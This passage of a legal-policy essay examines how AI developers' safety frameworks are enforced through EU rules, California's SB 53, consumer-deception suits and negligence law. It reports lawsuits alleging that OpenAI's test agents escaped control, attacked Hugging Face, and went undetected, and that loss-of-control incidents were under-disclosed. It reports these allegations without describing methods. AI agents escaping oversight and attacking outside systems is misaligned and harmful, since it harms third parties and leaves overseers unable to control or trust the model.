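Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty, but still has the same duties under the Act as the signatories.

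The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, four months ago. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, 3% would be $600 million, while the maximum for a single violation in California is $1 million.

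The AI Office can also assess whether a company's measures are good enough, a job that none of the three American laws clearly gives an official. But the public sees less, because the fullest documents go to the AI Office and a company may publish only a summary.

### When a safety promise is deceptive

A company can also become liable for a voluntary promise under laws that aren't specific to AI. In the United States, federal and state consumer laws have long prohibited deceptive business practices. If a company tells customers that it tests its models in sealed environments, and it doesn't, the claim may be deceptive even though no law required the tests.

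California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is testing this approach in a lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He sued on 16 November 2026 under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and asked the court to treat the company's conduct as a public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight in its experiments, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

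The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Breaking an internal policy isn't enough by itself to prove deception, because customers never saw the policy, but it matters as evidence that what the company told them was untrue. The state uses OpenAI's incident counts similarly. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. The court will have to decide whether both figures refer to the same kind of event.

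OpenAI disputes California's account. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI has since published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. The case is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

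The complaint's front page lists claims of unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. An unfair competition claim can overlap with SB 53, since an "unlawful" practice generally means one that breaks some other law. Bonta wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of related profits, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Californian courts have sometimes counted each misled customer as a separate violation, in which case penalties for 400 customers would equal SB 53's $1 million maximum.

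Private groups have used the same law more broadly. In November Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies "have no realistic plan" to prevent continued harm. It quotes at length from their own warnings, including one in the stock-market filing in which Anthropic declared its research threshold met. If that approach succeeds, candour will carry more legal risk, and a company's lawyers may advise it to publish fewer warnings.

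### Negligence and the standard of care

A company can be liable for negligence if it fails to take reasonable care and that failure harms someone. Voluntary lists can affect what counts as reasonable care because courts look at what others in the industry do. If most leading developers test a model before release, a developer that skips the test has to explain why. SB 53 could also help a plaintiff, since its opening findings describe published frameworks as an "industry best practice".

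A company can be liable for negligence even if it follows industry practice. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, tugboats lost two barges in a storm that their crews could have avoided with working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI company would likewise have difficulty defending poor security by arguing that its competitors' security was no better.

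American courts generally let a jury hear that a company broke its own internal rules, but don't treat those rules as the legal standard. One reason is that companies with strict rules would otherwise be easier to sue than companies with lax ones. This concern predates language models and is also the main objection to SB 53.

Since the start of 2026, California law has also barred a company that developed or used an AI from escaping liability by claiming that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the provision. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, relied on it in September when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the suit is based on the state's computer-crime law rather than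 negligence, and asks for an order to prevent another attack. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

Negligence law is limited because it usually requires an injured person who can sue afterwards. It could compensate Hugging Face for a break-in, but it is much less useful against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company responsible, or against a skipped test that happened to do no harm.

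### Will companies write weaker rules?

The main objection to enforcing a company's own framework is that the company will respond by promising less. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini that under SB 53 it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that preventing catastrophe requires verified compliance, but that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions".

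Raising the fines wouldn't solve this, because larger fines would discourage companies from making strict promises even as they gave them more reason to keep the ones they made. California's fines are so low that both effects are probably small for a company that earns billions, and reputation may matter more.

So far the evidence is mixed. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, as the objection predicts. But its stated reasons were ambiguous tests, politics and cost, and it had begun loosening the policy in 2024, before the law existed. OpenAI, by contrast, published a framework that covers more dangers than its voluntary one, because Californian and European law required it to. The accusation over the missing tiers may discourage OpenAI from being so specific again.

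SB 53 requires a company to publish and justify each material change to its framework, so the public can see when the company weakens or deletes a promise. But a developer writing its first framework can start with a weak one without having to explain it, because the requirement applies only to changes.

A better answer is for the law to set minimum content for each framework. SB 53 requires a framework to cover the security of model weights and internal use, though a company can write very little about either. The European code goes further by requiring measurable risk tiers and a security goal that covers certain attackers. A legislature could add a similar minimum without choosing the tests itself, by requiring each framework to name a responsible officer, state when tests take place and specify what happens if a model fails.

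Someone also has to judge whether the framework is adequate. According to Stanford Law School, California came close to having a body to do this under SB 1047, an earlier bill that included a regulatory board, mandatory audits and bans on some deployments, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a release, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a national law would need emergency powers in case the government learned of an imminent catastrophe.

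Several bills of this kind are pending in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three: the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. Each would create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Until the law sets a minimum standard for frameworks, negligence law offers some protection against weak ones. A company with an unusually weak framework is less likely to be fined under SB 53, but if its model hurts someone, the plaintiff can compare the framework with competitors' and ask why the company promised so much less. That argument loses its force if all developers weaken their frameworks together, and then only a legal minimum would constrain them.
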